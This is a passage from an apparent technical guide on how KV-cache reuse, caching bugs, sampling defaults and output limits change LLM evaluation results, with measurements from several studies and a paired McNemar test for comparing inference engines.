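The FP32 experiment is good evidence that rounding can make cached and cache-free replies diverge, but it is harder to believe that rounding alone made every pair diverge. In the experiment's FP16 half, the two versions disagreed at a rate of about 1.1%. If that is the share of tokens that differed, about 76% of 128-token replies should diverge, and only about 1% should do so at the first token. In the main experiment, every pair diverged, most at the first token. The average KL divergence was above 10, which is natural once two replies have different text but does not explain why they split so early.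 After one step, Mistral's vectors from the two runs were already almost unrelated in the first layer. Chodavarapu and Xu put the average rounding error at 0.036%, which could hardly have caused this if both runs were processing the same token. Another difference between the two programs may have contributed.

The study also does not show that caching improves accuracy. The models solved only 1 to 7% of the problems, partly because the 128-token limit cut off many replies. Greedy decoding should give the same reply with all five seeds, so the 3,500 greedy pairs per model represent only 700 independent problems. The study did not test reuse between requests.

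Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, tested the effect of the cache. The model, a 14-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen2.5, wrote three lines of reasoning, merged them and gave an answer. For each of 200 questions from the science test GPQA, Lorup stopped the model just before the merge and had it continue twice, once with the cache it had built while writing and once with a cache recomputed from the same tokens.

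In BF16, 166 of the 200 continuations differed, as did 49 final answers. Accuracy barely changed, because 9 questions were right only with the original cache and 11 only with the fresh one. In FP32, no continuation differed. Lorup then swapped the caches between the two versions in BF16. The continuation followed the cache in all 24 divergent cases tested, and in all 43 with a later version of the model. This confirms that the difference lies in the stored keys and values. Researchers who save a partial reply as text and resume it later may therefore not get the continuation that the model would originally have written.

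### Prefix reuse in multi-turn tool use

The most detailed measurements of reuse between requests come from *Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026). Patodiya ran 80 multi-turn episodes from BFCL, the test of tool use. In each episode, a model handled several user requests by calling simulated tools, and the engine received about ten prompts on average. Patodiya used greedy decoding and sent the prompts one at a time so that batching could not affect the results. The tests covered three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in ten configurations, eight on llama.cpp and two on vLLM.

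Patodiya ran every configuration twice with prefix reuse off, and the two runs matched in every token and every reported probability over 277,280 tokens. With prefix reuse on, between 36% and 91% of episodes differed from the run without it, depending on the configuration. On vLLM with 16-bit weights, 62.5% of episodes differed for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. An episode counts as different if any token changes, even if the meaning stays the same.

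Patodiya then examined how quantized weights affect this, using Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp and ten random orders of the episodes. The last column gives the typical change that prefix reuse made to the top-two margin, in logits:

| Weight format | Episodes that diverged | Range over ten orders | Median change in margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 35.0–40.0% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 57.5–61.3% | 0.10 |
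| 4-bit | 82.5% | 80.0–85.0% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 72.5–81.2% | 0.14 |

The difference between four and three bits could be due to the choice of episodes, but the rise from 16 bits to four is clear. Quantization might cause it by creating more near-ties or by increasing the numerical difference between the cached and recomputed versions. The measurements fit the second explanation better. The share of tokens with a margin below 0.1 was 0.5 to 0.6% in every format, and the average share per episode was only 1.2 times as high at three bits as at 16. The average change in the margin was 4.9 times as large at three bits as at 16.

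For four-bit weights, Patodiya also counted how often the chosen token flipped at each size of margin, up to the first difference in each episode:

| Top-two margin without reuse | Positions | Flipped |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.01–0.03 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.03–0.1 | 33 | 14 |
| 0.1–0.3 | 90 | 22 |
| 0.3–1 | 246 | 20 |
| 1–3 | 629 | 4 |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 |

Patodiya also tested whether the four-bit model's extra divergence came from its rounded weights or from the arithmetic llama.cpp uses for them. Converting the four-bit weights back into a 16-bit file kept their rounded values almost exactly but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Over four orders of the episodes, divergence fell from 81.9% to 33.4%, close to the original 16-bit model's 37.5%. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the kernels used for four-bit weights.

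On the graphics card Patodiya used, llama.cpp runs one kernel for quantized weights when it processes up to eight tokens at once and another when it processes more. Both kernels first round the model's intermediate values to eight bits, so a tiny difference in a value can become a full rounding step. Patodiya did not determine whether this rounding or the switch between kernels matters more, or whether other engines' quantized kernels behave the same way.

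### State left over from earlier requests

When Patodiya ran the same workload twice with prefix reuse on, the two runs often differed as well. The main cause on llama.cpp was a separate server-level prompt cache, added in October 2025 and turned on by default. It keeps whole conversations in the computer's main memory and retrieves the one with the longest matching beginning, so what it retrieves depends on what the server has handled before.

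Patodiya repeated an 80-episode run of the four-bit Qwen2.5-7B. With this cache at its default setting, 31 episodes changed. With it off, only one changed, the first, which had started with an empty cache in the first run but not in the second. When Patodiya put another complete run between the two, 62 episodes changed at the default setting and still only one with the cache off. Under five random orders without a run in between, 20 to 29% of episodes changed at the default setting.

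vLLM has no such second cache, but it does keep its prefix cache while the server is running. When Patodiya started a new server for each run, no episodes changed. When both runs shared a server, 7 of 80 changed in one session with Qwen2.5-7B and 22 in another.

Patodiya sent GSM8K problems to llama.cpp four times each, twice with a cold cache, which holds nothing for the prompt, and twice with a warm one, which holds the keys and values from an earlier request. Replies from the same cache state always matched, but cold and warm replies differed on 2 of 100 problems with 16-bit weights and on 43 to 60 with quantized weights. The differences were therefore not random. The output depends on both the request and the state of the cache, and the user sends only the request.

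Patodiya measured accuracy on the GSM8K problems because the models completed too few of the tool-use episodes for a useful comparison. In 1,300 comparisons over 500 problems, a warm cache turned 13 wrong answers right and 7 right answers wrong. This raised accuracy by 0.46 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +1.15. Lorup's result and Verma's earlier test of prefix caching also fit random variation better than a loss of quality.

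Patodiya's first count of changed answers was about four times too high because the scorer accepted only the answer format in the prompt. It wrongly rejected 13 to 37% of the replies, which used another clear format. Patodiya had saved the full replies, so correcting the scorer didn't require running the models again.

### Caching bugs

While rounding slightly changes the correct keys and values, a caching bug gives the model the wrong ones, such as those of other tokens or another request. Exact arithmetic would not fix this bug, because the model would still be using the wrong keys and values.

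One kind of bug matches a request with someone else's cache entry. Two different prefixes can in principle have the same hash, and the engine would then reuse keys and values from unrelated text. vLLM (2025) noted in February that someone who knew another user's prompt might be able to cause such a collision on purpose. vLLM's documentation recommends the stronger SHA-256 hash for servers with several customers, which adds about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens. A similar mismatch could occur if an engine left the adapter or picture out of a block's label.

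Turning off prefix caching does not rule out a fault in the KV cache. When an engine gives a block of memory to a new request, it may read values left there by the previous one. According to *KV block corruption in base scheduler*, vLLM's greedy outputs changed between runs when four or five requests ran at once, even with prefix caching off. A fix proposed to vLLM in May 2026 clears reallocated blocks for more types of model.

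Stale data can affect a score without changing any text. vLLM can report the probability of each token in a prompt, which some benchmarks use to compare answer options. In *Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching*, factnn (2026) found that when vLLM reused a cached prefix, it did not fill in the probabilities for the reused tokens. It returned whatever was already in the memory reserved for them, so the values changed with the order of the requests.

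Reusing a cache can also give new tokens the wrong positions. If the cache holds 80 tokens, the next should be the 81st. If the program starts counting from one again, the model processes the new question as if it were at the beginning of the document. Zhang warns that this mistake, or letting the new tokens attend to only part of the prefix, makes the outputs diverge.

Special kernels for shared prefixes can also have faults. When many requests begin with the same text, vLLM can use "cascade attention", which processes the shared part once for all of them. Cho (2025) traced repetitive replies to this feature, and turning it off solved the problem. Cho first noticed a difference after changing only the number of GPUs that shared the model. A related report described repetition with 50 requests at a time but not with 100, so a test at only one load could have missed it.

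Other reported problems have no established cause. Patodiya cites a May 2025 issue in vLLM's tracker in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% with prefix caching on, in a workload that involved recomputation. Developers closed the issue without a systematic investigation. The 18-point drop is far larger than the balanced changes in the controlled studies, so a bug is more likely than rounding unless the test was very small.

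In a 2024 report to vLLM, a user sent the same 16 requests to one server with prefix caching and one without. Five of the 16 completions differed, and the server with caching also didn't reproduce the results of its own previous run. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user describes requests that shared a system prompt and all produced endlessly repeating output. Slightly changing the system prompt stopped the repetition immediately. The user suspected a bad cache entry, which is consistent with this behavior, but did not prove it.

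### Reuse that loses information

Some forms of caching change the model's results by design. For example, engines can quantize the KV cache to save memory, as they do with weights. Zhang stored a 692-token text in eight bits instead of 16, which reduced the cache from 102 to 51 megabytes. The reply matched the 16-bit version for only 16 of 32 tokens. Both replies were fluent, but one example is weak evidence about quality. The question-by-question comparison used for quantized weights also works for a quantized cache.

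Engines can also reuse cached results for text that is not at the start of the prompt. An application that answers questions from a document collection may put document B after document A in one prompt and after document C in the next. Prefix caching cannot reuse the results for B, because the text before it has changed. Some systems therefore process each document separately and join the stored results. The keys and values for B then contain no information from A, and position numbering restarts with each document. Position alignment, the simplest repair, renumbers the positions but cannot supply the missing context.

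Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, compared repairs on five models and 2,150 questions. They scored each method by how much of the benefit of having the documents it preserved:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{no documents}}}{S_{\text{full computation}} - S_{\text{no documents}}}$$

If a model scores 30 without the documents, 70 with full computation and 50 with a reused cache, it has recovered 0.5 of the benefit. The averages over the five models include a four-bit cache and three repair methods:

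| Method | Scientific papers | Single documents | Several documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Position alignment | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Four-bit cache | 0.54 | 0.48 | −0.03 |
| CacheBlend | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| LegoLink | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| KVPacket | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

CacheBlend recomputes 15% of the tokens, while LegoLink recomputes only the first two tokens of each separately stored piece after the first. KVPacket places a few specially trained tokens around each piece. The missing context matters most for questions whose answer depends on several documents, and on these all three methods recover only about half of the benefit. With the four-bit cache, the models did slightly worse on these questions than with no documents.

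The loss also depends heavily on the model. On questions about several documents, position alignment alone recovered 41% of the benefit for Llama-3.1-8B but 3% for Qwen3-8B. A developer who tested this reuse only on Llama could badly misjudge its effect on Qwen.

Shi and colleagues also tested models on caches written by another version of the same model. Exact reuse also requires the same weights, because different weights give different keys and values for the same text. Most repair methods lost little accuracy, but KVPacket lost up to 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1. An operator who wants exact reuse should clear the cache whenever the weights change.

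### Choosing a setting

It is reasonable to leave ordinary prefix caching on when estimating average accuracy. It saves time, and the controlled studies of cache reuse found no clear effect on accuracy. If the deployed service uses it, the test should too.

A developer who needs to compare individual replies should turn prefix reuse off or control what is in the cache. Otherwise a failure may disappear when the developer repeats the request because the cache has changed. Replies to two prompts tested at different times on a shared server may also differ because of what other people sent in between.

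Turning off the server-level prompt cache can slow requests much less than recomputing every prompt. In Patodiya's tests with four-bit weights, the average request took 0.290 seconds with llama.cpp's default settings, 0.305 with the server-level prompt cache off, and 0.871 when every prompt was recomputed. Restarting the server, which clears everything, took 2.2 seconds. These figures are for one request at a time, so a busy server may behave differently.

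With the server-level cache off, repeating the same requests in the same order gave almost identical results. Changing the order still affected 12 to 20 of the 80 episodes, because each episode began with whatever the previous one had left in the cache. Patodiya removed this effect by sending a fixed, unrelated prompt before every episode.

Cached and recomputed replies can still differ. Making them agree requires batch-invariant kernels, such as those in SGLang's deterministic mode. Patodiya notes that LMSYS measured that mode's 34% slowdown with the cache off, so the figure may not apply to a server that depends on prefix caching.

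### Testing the cache

Patodiya's sequence of four passes works as a general test. With one request at a time and greedy decoding, the evaluator sends each prompt twice with a cold cache and twice with a warm one, and saves the token IDs and the probabilities of the top two tokens. The pattern of differences narrows down the cause:

| Cold replies match each other | Warm replies match each other | Cold matches warm | Likely explanation |
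|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No visible effect on these prompts |
| Yes | Yes | No | Rounding, or a bug that repeats consistently |
| Yes | No | Varies | The cache changed between the warm passes |
| No | Varies | Varies | A cause other than prefix reuse |

The evaluator can tell rounding from a bug in the second row by checking the margin between the top two candidates at the first token that differs. If the margin was small, rounding is the likely cause. In Patodiya's four-bit test, no token with a margin above 3 flipped, so a flip at such a margin would suggest a bug. If the model is small enough, the evaluator can also repeat the comparison in FP32, which should remove nearly all differences due to rounding but not those caused by a mismatched entry.

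Comparing cached and recomputed replies requires long replies, because differences can start late. In Lorup's experiment, half of the differences began more than 88 tokens into the continuation, and the latest began at token 453. Zhang found a perfect match between cached and recomputed replies, but checked only 24 tokens.

The evaluator must also confirm that the cache was empty before the cold pass. Patodiya found that llama.cpp's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place. The failure showed up in the number of reused tokens, which llama.cpp reports with each reply. That number should be zero for a cold pass and close to the length of the shared prefix for a warm pass.

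vLLM's replies are less reliable for this check. In version 0.11.0, the field for reused tokens was empty even when the cache was working, and Patodiya had to use the server log, which showed that 87 to 99% of prompt tokens came from the cache. A user of a much newer version describes the same problem in *(Possible bug) --enable-prompt-tokens-details not working?* (2026), even with the option for these details switched on. An empty field does not mean zero, so the safest way to get a cold cache on vLLM is to restart the server and check the hit rate in its log.

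Some bugs appear only when the engine handles several requests at once, so sending one request at a time will not reveal them. To test for these bugs, an evaluator can send requests that share a long prefix but end with different random codes, and ask the model to repeat the code. The evaluator should run this test at several loads, including four or five requests at a time, and continue until the cache is full and the engine has to reuse memory. If a reply contains another request's code, the engine has mixed up their data.

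## Fixing the sampling settings and output limits

After the model produces its logits, the engine chooses a token and decides whether to continue. A few settings control both steps. If a request omits one, the engine uses a default, which varies between engines.

### How the settings narrow the choice

Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, while top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The engine rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then draws a token.

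In this invented example, the model is choosing the first word of its reply to the question about minutes in three hours:

| First word | Model's probability | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.85 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three | 50% | 51.5% | 80% |
| There | 25% | 25.8% | 20% |
| 180 | 15% | 15.5% | 0% |
| In | 7% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Well | 3% | 0% | 0% |

With the first setting, the top three words add up to 90%, so the engine keeps the fourth to reach 95% and drops only "Well". With the second, halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, giving "Three" 73% and "There" 18%. Together they exceed 85%, so the engine drops the rest.

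The order of these steps also matters. If the engine applied top-p before temperature, "180" would survive and have a 7% chance of being chosen. Unsloth recommends applying top-p first when running the reasoning model QwQ-32B on llama.cpp. It also warns that llama.cpp sets another filter, min-p, to 0.1 by default. At that setting, min-p removes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, which would exclude "Well" under the first setting even without top-p.

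### Penalties for repetition

A repetition penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, gives the usual formula for a token with logit $z$ and a penalty of $\theta$:

$$z' = \begin{cases} z/\theta & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ z\,\theta & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is writing JSON and the next token should be another quotation mark, which has a logit of 20. The runner-up, which has not appeared yet, has a logit of 17. A repetition penalty of 1.1 lowers the quotation mark's logit to 18.2, which is still the highest. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 15.4, so the model picks the runner-up and the JSON breaks.

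Hollows asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write JSON for 200 real schemas. Without a repetition penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid. At a penalty of 1.1, Ollama's default, 95.5% were valid, and at 1.3 only 23% were. vLLM and llama.cpp gave similar results at 1.3 (24% and 29%). With llama.cpp's default of penalizing only the last 64 tokens, 12% were valid, because the penalty then fell mostly on the punctuation that JSON needs next.

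The same penalty also varies in strength between models. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes how much the formula subtracts. Hollows ran five models with 5 added to every logit and again with 5 subtracted. Without a penalty, the greedy outputs were identical. With a penalty of 1.3, between 58% and 96% of tokens differed, mostly because the two texts had diverged early.

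Presence and frequency penalties avoid this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts it once, and a frequency penalty subtracts it for each earlier use. But frequency penalties can ruin long reasoning. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali et al., 2025) explains that common tokens build up such large penalties that the model eventually cannot use them, and the text becomes incoherent.

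### Short limits and missed stops

A very short output limit gives an obviously wrong score, but a moderately short one can give a believable score. Verma recorded how many of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K replies hit each limit:

| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Replies cut off |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With reasoning switched on and a limit of 256, accuracy was 8.4%, because the model used up its tokens before it reached an answer.

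Unlike rounding, which can raise or lower scores, a short output limit only lowers them. When Verma raised the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 problems, 197 answers improved and none got worse. On the full test, raising it further to 4,096 improved no answers and lengthened the average reply only from 290 to 293 tokens, so it added little computation.

Reasoning models need much higher output limits. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting the limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that a limit of 1,024 tokens lowered Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 72.2% to 53.5%, while models without reasoning stayed fairly stable. Comparing the two kinds of model under the same short limit is therefore unfair. Even a very high limit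 may be too low for hard tasks. On a coding test in *GVS5H* (2026), raising Qwen3.8-27B's limit from 128,000 tokens to 250,000 added 3.2 points to its score.

An output limit can also make training look more effective than it was. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small reasoning model's scores by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the evaluation forced the models to answer when they reached the limit, the trained model scored between 0.9 points below and 1.5 points above the original. Much of the apparent gain probably came from the trained model finishing more of its replies within the limit.

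An engine can also fail to stop when a reply is finished. It has a list of tokens that end a reply, but some models use one token for the end of a turn and another for padding or the end of a document. Unsloth lists two such tokens for QwQ-32B. If the engine's list omits the end-of-turn token, the model may correctly answer "180", end its turn, and then generate a new question and the answer "300". A scorer that takes the last number would mark the reply wrong. A stop string can instead end a reply too early. For example, if the evaluator stops generation at the first blank line, the reply may end after its opening sentence.

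### Where defaults come from

Many developers publish recommended settings in a file called `generation_config.json`. The documentation for Modular's inference engine describes a common order of priority, in which the user's value comes first, then the file's, then the engine's default. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* says that the company, which hosts models, also takes its defaults from the file.

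vLLM changed its policy. An older example, vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, notes that the engine ignored the file unless the user asked for it. Later documentation from vLLM says that it applies the file by default. An upgrade can therefore change the sampling even if the evaluator's script stays the same. The file can also defeat a partial override. If it sets top-k to 1, the engine always takes the most likely token, whatever temperature the user requests.

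One settings file cannot suit every use of a model. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights* reproduces Qwen's advice to use a temperature of 0.6 for some coding tasks with reasoning on, and a temperature of 0.7 with a presence penalty of 1.5 when reasoning is off. Ollama packages the model with a temperature of 1 and a presence penalty of 1.5. The official advice can also be inconsistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, PhilippeEiffel points out that one Qwen3.6 model card gives two different top-p values for the same mode.

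Hosted models also have default reasoning settings. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that does not specify the effort level runs at medium, whereas on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Someone who compared the two models by changing only the model name in such a request would also be comparing two effort levels.

### The August 2026 factorial study

In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of defaults by testing every combination of three models, five frameworks, six benchmarks and four generation modes. The models were Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, all tuned to follow instructions. Four benchmarks tested factual knowledge and two tested social bias.

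The reference was a direct call to transformers. The other frameworks were transformers' "pipeline" wrapper, LangChain on top of that wrapper, vLLM, and Ollama, which runs llama.cpp. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, their defaults were:

| Setting | Transformers, pipeline and LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-p | 0.8 | Off | 0.9 |
| Top-k | 20 | Off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.1 | Off | 1.1 |
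| Output limit | 20 tokens | 16 tokens | None |

The first mode used greedy decoding with a limit of 256 tokens. The second used the same sampling settings and limit everywhere. The third kept the limit but left the other settings at their defaults, and the fourth left everything at its default. Masoudian and colleagues collected one reply per question in the greedy mode and five in the others. They then counted significant differences from the reference, out of 33 comparisons per framework (three models on 11 metrics):

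| Framework | Greedy | Matched sampling | Defaults, 256-token limit | All defaults |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pipeline | 0 | 2 | 17 | 19 |
| LangChain | 16 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| vLLM | 10 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| Ollama | 20 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Total, out of 132 | 46 | 53 | 74 | 86 |

The pipeline's rise from 2 to 17 is puzzling because Masoudian and colleagues attribute it to default settings but list the same defaults for the pipeline and the reference.

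They also measured how much the five frameworks' scores varied for the same model and benchmark. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance was 0.00074 with greedy decoding, 0.00112 with matched sampling, 0.00118 with default sampling and a fixed limit, and 0.00190 with all defaults. The variance with greedy decoding is 39% of the variance with all defaults, so they conclude that roughly 39% of the variability a user sees with default settings can come from the framework itself. Letting the output limits differ as well adds 0.00072, or another 38%. These shares depend on the order in which the settings change, and Masoudian and colleagues caution that they are not an exact causal breakdown.

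Arithmetic does not explain all of the 39%. LangChain ran the same engine and weights as the reference, yet with greedy decoding it shifted Llama's metrics by an average of 4.9 points. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this shift to differences in prompt handling, which comparing token IDs would reveal. Ollama shifted the metrics by 5.5 points, but it used a converted model file as well as its own template and tokenizer, so the study cannot separate their effects.

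vLLM nearly matched the reference for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this to its kernels. A repetition penalty is another possible cause. Transformers applies one of 1.1 to Qwen by default and vLLM does not, and the study's list of greedy settings does not mention it. Greedy decoding doesn't turn this penalty off. When the second mode set the penalty to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference on the factual tests, across all four frameworks, fell from 1.7 points to 0.7.

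The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama's disagreement rate with the reference reached 48% on one of the bias tests, while Gemma's never exceeded 13%. All three models are very small, and the tests were in English and mostly needed short answers, so the study provides little evidence about large models or long reasoning. Masoudian and colleagues also ran the models on only one type of GPU, the RTX 3090. Some tests had enough questions (58,492 in one case) for small differences to be statistically significant.

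### Greedy decoding and reasoning models

Masoudian and colleagues recommend greedy decoding for comparing frameworks because it removes sampling noise, but developers of reasoning models often advise against it. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 for Qwen3's thinking mode, and warns that greedy decoding can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 for similar reasons.

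Measurements on open models support this advice. Pipis, Garg and colleagues sampled 20 replies per AIME problem at each of six temperatures in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They counted a reply as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of replies from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distillation looped, as did 37% from the 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy replies, while QwQ-32B, whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%.

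Pipis and colleagues argue that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping. Suppose the larger model takes a useful next step 70% of the time and repeats an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model has not learned which of five possible steps is useful, it may give each one a 14% probability and still give repetition 30%. Greedy decoding then chooses repetition every time, while sampling usually chooses one of the other steps. A higher temperature breaks most loops but does not correct what the smaller models failed to learn, so they still write longer replies than necessary.

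Greedy decoding can also lower accuracy considerably. On a mathematics set in *Beyond Sharpening*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 12.7% and 31.5% with the same two settings. Both models are small, and the gap may be narrower for large models that rarely loop.

Wrong settings have also distorted public results. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users often reported anomalous benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of these cases to misused decoding settings but gives no number. Moonshot responded by enforcing a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for thinking mode in its own service. Other hosts could still use the wrong settings, so Moonshot's Vendor Verifier checks that they enforce the same values.

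Other developers no longer let users choose the sampling settings. Schmalbach reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and that future Gemini models will reject requests that include them. According to a user's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for non-default values. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the router ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5, so an evaluator who requests temperature zero still gets a reply, but the decoding may not be greedy.

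Evaluators can resolve the conflict by using different settings for different questions. Greedy decoding is suitable for comparing two engines on a model that gives short answers and does not loop. To measure what a reasoning model can do, the evaluator should use the developer's recommended settings and average several runs. Moonshot averages 32 runs on AIME 2025, with a limit of 98,304 tokens. To predict how a particular application will behave, the evaluator should copy that application's settings, even if they are poor. For example, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *goruck/home-generative-agent v3.36.0*, this home assistant had been sending Gemini 3 models a temperature of 0.2 on every turn by default, so a test at 1.0 would not have measured what its users were getting.

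### Setting and checking the values

The evaluator should send every setting the endpoint accepts, including those meant to be off. In most engines, the values that turn these settings off are 1.0 for the repetition penalty and 0 for min-p and the presence and frequency penalties. To check whether a hosted model applies the temperature setting, the evaluator can send the same open-ended prompt 20 times at 0 and 20 times at 1.0. If the replies vary about as much in both sets, the endpoint probably isn't applying the setting.

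Most engines also report why each reply ended, typically "stop" for a normal ending and "length" for one that hit the limit. Verma recommends trying higher limits on a small separate set of questions until few replies hit the limit and the score levels off. The evaluator should then read the replies that still hit it. A reply that was making progress needs a higher limit, but a looping one will probably hit any limit. If the loop occurs at the deployed settings, it should count as a failure, because users would see it.

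## Comparing scores across inference engines and reporting the setup

Once the prompt, arithmetic, cache and sampling settings are controlled, an evaluator can measure the effect of the engine itself. This matters when a team moves a model from transformers to a faster engine, or compares its own score with one that someone else measured on another stack. As with quantized models, total scores can match even when many answers have changed, so the evaluator has to compare the engines question by question.

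### Setting up a fair comparison

The evaluator picks a reference implementation, often transformers, and runs the other engines under the same conditions. Every engine should load the same weights at the same precision. llama.cpp and Ollama need the weights in the GGUF file format, and converting the originals is safer than downloading a ready-made file. In Masoudian and colleagues' study of default settings, for example, the Ollama file came from Ollama's own registry, and its weights differed from the others.

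The prompts should be built outside the engines and passed in as finished strings or token IDs. The hardware, number of GPUs, output limit and decoding settings should stay the same, and sending one request at a time removes batch effects. Running the reference twice with the same setup shows how much its answers vary between runs.

For each question, the evaluator should save the raw reply, the extracted answer, the score and any error from the server. In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) asked small models to call tools and sent the tool descriptions in the request's dedicated field. Ollama rejected these requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because a flag in the models' templates marked them as unable to use tools. After its retries failed, the test program saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. Without a record of the server's error,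 anyone who scored the saved conversations would have given these models 0%, although they had never run.

When Tang and Zheng put the tool descriptions in the prompt text instead, Gemma-3-4B made a valid call every time it responded, and Phi-3 averaged 38%. With the original request, llama.cpp ran the same weights that Ollama had rejected. vLLM's default setup refused the request for both models they tried, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as plain text.

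The evaluator also has to decide whether to score by turn or by episode. In a test with several turns, the episode is the safer unit because one long episode can dominate a total taken over turns. Tang and Zheng's smallest Qwen model made valid calls in 85% of all its turns, but averaged only 34% per episode. Seven of its eight episodes failed within two turns, while the eighth ran for 41 turns of repeated valid calls.

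### Measuring how far two engines differ

The disagreement rate, used earlier for quantized models, also works for engines. If $y_i$ is an engine's final answer to question $i$ and $y_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's, the rate is:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(y_i \ne y_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match.

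The first point of divergence is the position $k$ of the first token that differs between the two replies. Since long replies can diverge later than short ones, Pape and colleagues also divide $k$ by the length of the longer reply. If replies of 100 and 120 tokens first differ at token 30, the result is 0.25. Identical replies get 1. If nearly every reply diverges within a few tokens, the cause is more likely a difference in the prompts or settings than rounding, because near-ties are rare at any single token.

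Log-probability error can reveal a numerical difference even when the text is the same. It compares the probabilities that the two engines gave to the tokens before the divergence, while both were still processing identical text:

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{t=1}^{k-1}\left(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}\right)^2}$$

An error of 0.1 in a token's log-probability is a relative change of about 10% in its probability, such as from 40% to 44%. Pape and colleagues found errors below 0.01 for most engines and larger errors for reasoning models.

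### A paired test

In an invented example, an evaluator gives 500 questions to a reference implementation, which gets 410 right, and to two other engines:

| Result | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reference and engine both right | 380 | 368 |
| Only the reference right | 30 | 42 |
| Only the engine right | 30 | 18 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 40 | 52 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 20 |

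Engine A scores 82%, the same as the reference, but gives a different answer to 80 questions, a disagreement rate of 16%. Engine B has the same disagreement rate but scores 77.2%.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the questions that one of the two setups got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are $n$ of these, with $b$ in favour of the reference and $c$ in favour of the engine. If the two are equally accurate, each question is like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven:

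$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

with a maximum of 1. Engine A's split is 30 to 30, so $p = 1$. Engine B's is 42 to 18, which gives $p = 0.003$, good evidence of a real loss. With many such questions an approximation is enough, and the Python library *evalci* (2026) switches to one at 25.

An unpaired test treats the scores of 82% and 77.2% as if they came from different sets of questions. It gives $p = 0.06$ for Engine B, so it would miss the loss at the usual 5% threshold. Some questions are hard for any setup, and pairing removes this shared variation without requiring more data, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it wherever practical.

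Engine A's result does not prove that it is as accurate as the reference. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{60}/500$, or about 1.5 points, so a true gap of up to 3 points in either direction would fit the data. Ruling out a smaller loss would require more questions.

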